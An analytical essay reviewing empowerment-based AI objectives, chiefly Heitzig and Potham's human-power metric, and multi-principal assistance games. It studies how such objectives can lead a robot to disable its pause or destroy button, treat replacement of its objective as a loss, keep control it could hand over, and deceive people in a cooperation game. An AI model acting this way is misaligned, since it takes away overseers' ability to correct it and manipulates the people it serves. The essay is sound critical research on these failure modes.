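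In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, the robot shuts down whenever a person comes within a fixed distance. Its own empowerment is zero there, so that term pushes it away from people. Transfer empowerment is higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, because the person can stop the robot by stepping forward or leave it running by stepping back. That term therefore pulls the robot toward the place where someone can switch it off. Ranking the terms strictly would not settle this conflict. Salge and Polani note that the person's empowerment nearly always differs at least slightly between actions, so if it ranked first, the other two terms would almost never affect the robot's choice.

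### From goals to a person's power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) give the robot no reward for its own power, so any reason it has to protect itself must come from its usefulness to people. They measure people's power as goal-attainment power. A year later, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* reworked this measure by deriving most of the formulas from axioms.

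A goal is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The person's capability for goal g, written C_g, is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise

C_g(now) = γ × the expected value of C_g at the next step,

which makes it the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. If γ is 0.99, a goal that someone is certain to reach in ten steps has a capability of 0.90. The axioms for this step require, for example, that only an unreachable goal scores zero. Many other formulas would also satisfy them, and Heitzig and Potham chose this one because it is the simplest.

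The axioms behind the formula for power, I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ, are more restrictive. In words, the main ones are:

- Only how attainable the goals are matters, not which goals they are.
- A goal the person can't reach adds nothing.
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Delaying every goal equally never changes which of two situations gives more power.
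- If a person faces two unconnected situations at once, their powers add up.

The third axiom requires ζ to be greater than 1, and the last one produces the logarithm.

With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between tea and coffee has a power of log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Someone else can choose only which of two coins to toss. One coin decides between tea and coffee, and the other between soup and salad. They can get any one of the four with probability 0.5, so their power is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. If a waiter brings one of the four at random whatever they ask for, their power is log₂(4 × 0.25²) = −2 bits.

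| Situation | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two certain outcomes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Choice between two coin tosses, four outcomes | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Four outcomes at random, no choice | 0 bits | −2 bits |

Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly because of this symmetry, in which full control over four outcomes gives 2 bits and leaving all four to chance gives −2. But the 2026 axioms also require some goal to include the person's present state. That goal always has a capability of 1, so power can't be negative. Including it changes the three values in the table to 1.58, 1 and 0.32 bits, which preserves their order but not the symmetry.

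The third axiom also has a drawback. Suppose someone has two possible goals and could reach one with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. An assistant that changed these to 0.9 and 0.1 would raise the sum of squares from 0.52 to 0.82, so it would count as helping. If the person is equally likely to want either goal, their average chance of success stays at 50 per cent, but if they want the second goal, their chance of reaching it falls by three quarters.

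One proposition relates this measure to empowerment. It covers a perfectly rational person who makes a single choice and might want any one of the outcomes:

power ≥ the maximum of [I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) × H(S | A)].

A is the person's action and S is the outcome. With ζ = 1, the right-hand side is ordinary empowerment, and larger values of ζ subtract a penalty for unpredictability. The two sides can differ considerably. In the building with four unreliable doors, people reach the room they choose with probability 0.625, so with ζ = 1 their power is log₂(4 × 0.625) ≈ 1.32 bits, while their empowerment is 0.45 bits. The inequality can fail for someone who makes mistakes, and it is only a conjecture for a series of choices.

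### How far is this from goal inference?

Heitzig and Potham's assistant needs a model of how people pursue each possible goal, just as an assistant that infers goals does. To infer goals from the same model, it would only need to add a prior over them, and it could start by treating all goals as equally likely.

Heitzig and Potham choose not to use the model that way, because people's goals change and the same behaviour often fits several goals. They also hope that statistics about people in general will be enough, so that nobody has to collect data about what a particular person wants.

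An assistant that avoids inferring goals can still be misled by a bad model of human behaviour. Suppose the assistant assumes that everyone can climb stairs, but the user is in a wheelchair. A goal-inferring assistant sees that she never goes upstairs and concludes that she doesn't want anything there. A power-based assistant assumes she can already reach every upstairs room, so it sees no reason to install a lift.

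### Adding people together

The next step combines everyone's power into one number:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum covers all the people and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours those with least. When ξ = 1, a person with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, someone with 1 bit adds ½, and someone with 2 bits adds ¼. Gains for people who already have a lot of power therefore hardly change P.

| First person | Second person | Total bits | P, with ξ = 1 |
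|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 | 1 |
| 1 bit | 3 bits | 4 | 0.68 |
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | 0 |
| 0 bits | 20 bits | 20 | just below 0 |

The axioms require the formula to treat everyone alike. Its value must rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their positions, and it must stay the same when a person with unlimited power is added.

This is stricter than Yang and colleagues' joint objective, which added up the two people's empowerment. Suppose moving some boxes would let the assisted person reach 40 cells instead of 8, but let the bystander reach only 4 instead of 12. The sum of their empowerment rises from 6.58 to 7.32 bits, so an assistant that maximises it moves the boxes. P falls from 2.26 to 1.86, so Heitzig and Potham's assistant would leave the boxes where they are.

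Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in 2025 so that no gain for another person could justify taking away someone's last bit. This works with only one other person, but if three people have 1 bit each, taking the first person's bit and raising the other two to 3 bits increases P from −0.58 to −0.32. According to a corollary in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, protecting someone's last bit against the gains of k others who also have 1 bit requires ξ to be at least log₂(k + 1). For eight billion people, ξ would have to be about 33, and the assistant would then give almost no weight to anyone but the person with the least power.

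Favouring the weakest doesn't always lead to equal shares. Suppose two people share one unit of a resource, and a share of m gives its owner m² bits, as might happen with equipment that is little use in parts. An even split gives each person 0.25 bits and makes the sum in the formula 1.68. Giving everything to one person lowers the sum to 1.5, which is better.

P also depends on which people are counted. If two people have 2 bits each, P is 1. When a third person with 2 bits arrives, P drops to 0.42, although nobody has lost anything. An assistant that updated this set as the population changed would therefore have a reason to discourage births and visitors. Heitzig and Potham keep the set of people fixed in their model and acknowledge that population ethics will become an issue in larger settings.

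### Adding up the future

The last formula combines P over time and over uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ].

E stands for the average over possible futures, η penalises swings in power over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty. The axioms allow formulas that ignore, favour or penalise swings in power, and Heitzig and Potham chose to penalise them. The robot then picks actions with a higher long-term score more often, but doesn't always pick the one with the highest score.

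Every step adds a positive amount to the sum in this formula, so a longer future can make L lower. Take one person with 3 bits, a γ of 0.99, and the other parameters equal to 1. Each step adds ⅛, and an endless life adds up to 12.5. If the person dies at once and the model treats this as the end of the game, the total is only 1, so immediate death scores better than endless life. If the model instead keeps counting the dead person at 0 bits forever, the total is 100, and death scores much worse, as it should. The worked examples in the two papers keep counting after a coma or the robot's destruction, but the general definition leaves this choice to whoever builds the model.

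### Orders, commitments and irreversible changes

Heitzig and Potham predict many kinds of behaviour from this objective, with very different amounts of support:

| Predicted behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Makes binding commitments | Proved for one perfectly rational person |
| Limits how many options it offers | Derived for a single choice by one person |
| Asks for confirmation | Calculated for one person and two commands |
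| Allows pausing but prevents its own destruction | Calculated in a small example with one person |
| Fetches a key, unlocks a door and moves aside | Learned in all five runs in one gridworld |
| Follows social norms, teaches skills, settles conflicts fairly | Argued |

A 2025 example explains following orders as a result of making commitments. A person wants either task A or task B, and a robot has two buttons. If the robot just does A, one goal is certain to be met and the person has 0 bits of power. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled, the person can only guess, so each goal has a probability of 0.5 and the person's power is log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit. If the robot commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, and the person presses the right one 90 per cent of the time, their power is log₂(2 × 0.9²) ≈ 0.70 bits. This option gives the person the most power, so the robot labels the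 buttons and obeys them without guessing which task the person wants.

This depends on the person being reliable. If they press the right button less than about 71 per cent of the time, their power with labelled buttons is below 0 bits. The robot then does better by choosing a task itself and doing it, so a confused or very young person would be the least likely to be given a choice.

The 2026 proposition about commitments is more general. If a perfectly rational person is unsure what the robot will do, the robot loses nothing by committing to what it was going to do anyway, and it usually gains because the person can plan around it. The proof assumes the robot can communicate its whole policy, which would be hard for anything more complicated than a few buttons.

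How often the robot asks for confirmation depends on details of the model. With the same error rate and discount factor, it asks twice in the 2025 version and once in the 2026 version. The 2026 version also counts the delay in the round that succeeds.

The objective discourages irreversible changes because it counts the power that people would have had later. In another 2025 example, the robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person could otherwise reach 100 goals, the robot provides the pill only when the chance that they will take it is below roughly one in a million at each step.

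The gridworld is the only learning experiment in the two papers. A simulated person stood behind a locked door, and every open cell was a possible goal. The result is encouraging because the robot had to carry out several steps in the right order. But the experiment had only one person and no pause button, so it didn't test how the robot would share power among several people or whether it would accept correction. The 2026 paper announces a companion paper on larger environments and empirical validation.

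### When stopping the assistant lowers people's power

According to the 2026 paper, correctability should emerge from the objective instead of being added as a separate rule. Its main evidence is an example with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which the robot can disable. The person has y bits of control while the robot is running and only x bits when it isn't. A working pause button adds one bit because it lets the person choose whether the robot is paused or running.

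The robot usually disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help permanently. For the pause button, it weighs the extra bit against the help people lose while it is paused. Let d = y − x be that loss, and let p be the probability that the person has the robot paused at any step. If ξ and η are both 1, the paper's equations imply that the robot keeps the pause button only when

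γp × (2^d − 1) < 1.

| Power lost while the robot is paused | Robot keeps the pause button if p is below (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | any value |
| 3 bits | 14% |
| 5 bits | 3.3% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% |

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives a much more reassuring threshold, about one in eleven, for a loss of 10 bits, but its proof uses 1/y as the penalty for having y bits, while its equations give 1/2^y.

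The 2025 version avoids this problem by counting goals instead of bits, but its threshold is also doubtful. In its example, the person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help, and p is 1 per cent. Heitzig and Potham report that the robot would disable both buttons only if the person could reach about 1 goal without it, but solving the example directly gives a threshold of about 49 goals. A robot that doubled what someone could do would therefore have a reason to disable the pause button.

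Soft maximisation doesn't help much. If the person would lose 10 bits and p is 1 per cent, disabling the button improves the long-term score by about 2.5 bits. With β = 5, the value used in the gridworld experiment, a robot choosing once between the two policies would be about 5,300 times as likely to disable the button as to leave it working.

These calculations use the robot's own estimate of how useful it is, and that estimate may be what needs correcting. Suppose a household robot manages someone's medicine and believes that pausing it would reduce their control by 5 bits. It starts ordering the wrong medicine, and the person begins pausing it one step in ten instead of one in a hundred. If the robot updates p past the 3.3 per cent threshold but doesn't recognise its mistake, it has a reason to disable the button. People try to stop a machine more often when it misbehaves, so this incentive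 would grow when correction matters most.

Replacing the robot's objective raises the same problem. If the robot calculates that people would have less power under the new objective, it will count the change as a permanent loss, much as it would count its own destruction.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it will eventually break down. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it, which would reduce d. A designer could also put the pause button where the robot can't disable it. That would be sensible, but it would add a separate rule of the kind the objective was meant to make unnecessary.

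### The assistant's own power

The objective neither rewards nor penalises the robot for gaining power. In a 2025 example, a robot opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels that people can read. The robot hands these over and keeps the rest, because people couldn't use the others and handing them over would delay opening the next box. If each box holds ten switches and people can read the labels on three, after five boxes people have 15 switches and the robot has 35. The robot would also flip its own switches if it had to do so to open the next box.

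Heitzig and Potham expect something similar in research, where the robot might understand many findings that people can't use. Whether this matters depends on whether the robot keeps serving people, so a working pause button becomes more important.

The objective can also reward deception. In another of their examples, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one defects, the defector is certain to succeed and the other succeeds with probability 1/3. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6. Someone who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, since 1/3 is more than 1/6. The robot therefore convinces each person that the other will defect. Both cooperate, so both beliefs are false, and the robot gets a higher score than it would if they had known the truth.

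Heitzig and Potham say the better result might justify the manipulation, but suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people expect one another to do and what they will actually do. Without such a penalty, the robot could also mislead people about whether it needs pausing.

### When people have a reason to mislead the assistant

Assistance games have a different problem when the robot helps several people, who may each gain by misrepresenting what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that learns what each person wants and then maximises, for example, the total of their rewards. A robot helping one person has the same aim as that person, but when it helps several, each wants it to give their own reward more weight.

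A theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 limits what any design can do about this. Fickinger and colleagues apply it to cases where people care little about their demonstrations compared with what the robot does afterwards. In these cases, a deterministic rule can give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide. In a 5 × 6 gridworld, they found that a simulated person could do better by demonstrating a route other than the one they preferred. With a partner whose tastes were more similar, the person did best by demonstrating their preferred route.

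Even when people are honest, the robot can fail to learn which option is best for the group. Suppose one person values option A at 0.55 and C at 0.45, and another values B at 0.55 and C at 0.45. If each demonstrates only their favourite, the robot sees A and B and never learns that C is the best compromise, worth 0.90 in total instead of 0.55. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot that first watches and then commits to one option can lose value this way in every later round, but that it loses nothing with one person whose demonstrations are always optimal.

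Heitzig and Potham's assistant gives people no reason for this form of lying, because it ignores what they seem to want. For the same reason, it can't look for the best compromise between their actual wishes. It does, however, give people a reason to appear weak. With ξ = 1, giving one more bit to someone who has 1 bit improves the sum four times as much as giving it to someone who has 3. A person with 3 bits could therefore get help ahead of others by hiding their savings or pretending to be clumsy.

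Lying about goals also becomes a problem again when the assistant takes orders from several people, because the result about commitments covers only one person. If two people press different buttons, the assistant needs a rule for choosing between them, and Gibbard's theorem applies to such rules. It also needs such a rule when one member of a household wants to press the pause button and another doesn't.

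Fickinger and colleagues discourage lying by making people lose more reward from it than they could gain. People operate the robot themselves for a while and receive the rewards of what they do. The robot then makes one final choice by plurality vote, counting each person's most frequent action as their vote. Suppose nobody values their favourite action at more than 0.6, and everyone prefers it to their next choice by more than 0.1. If each person acts more than 12 times, changing their vote takes at least six dishonest actions, which together lose them more than the 0.6 they could gain.

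Later that year, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues extended the idea in a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), to what they call collegial games, in which people earn a large enough share of the reward through their own work. When they do, their work reveals their preferences, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do. The condition fits a robot that helps in a workshop where people still do most of the work. It fits less well as the robot takes over more of it, because people then earn less from their own actions and lose less by misleading the robot.
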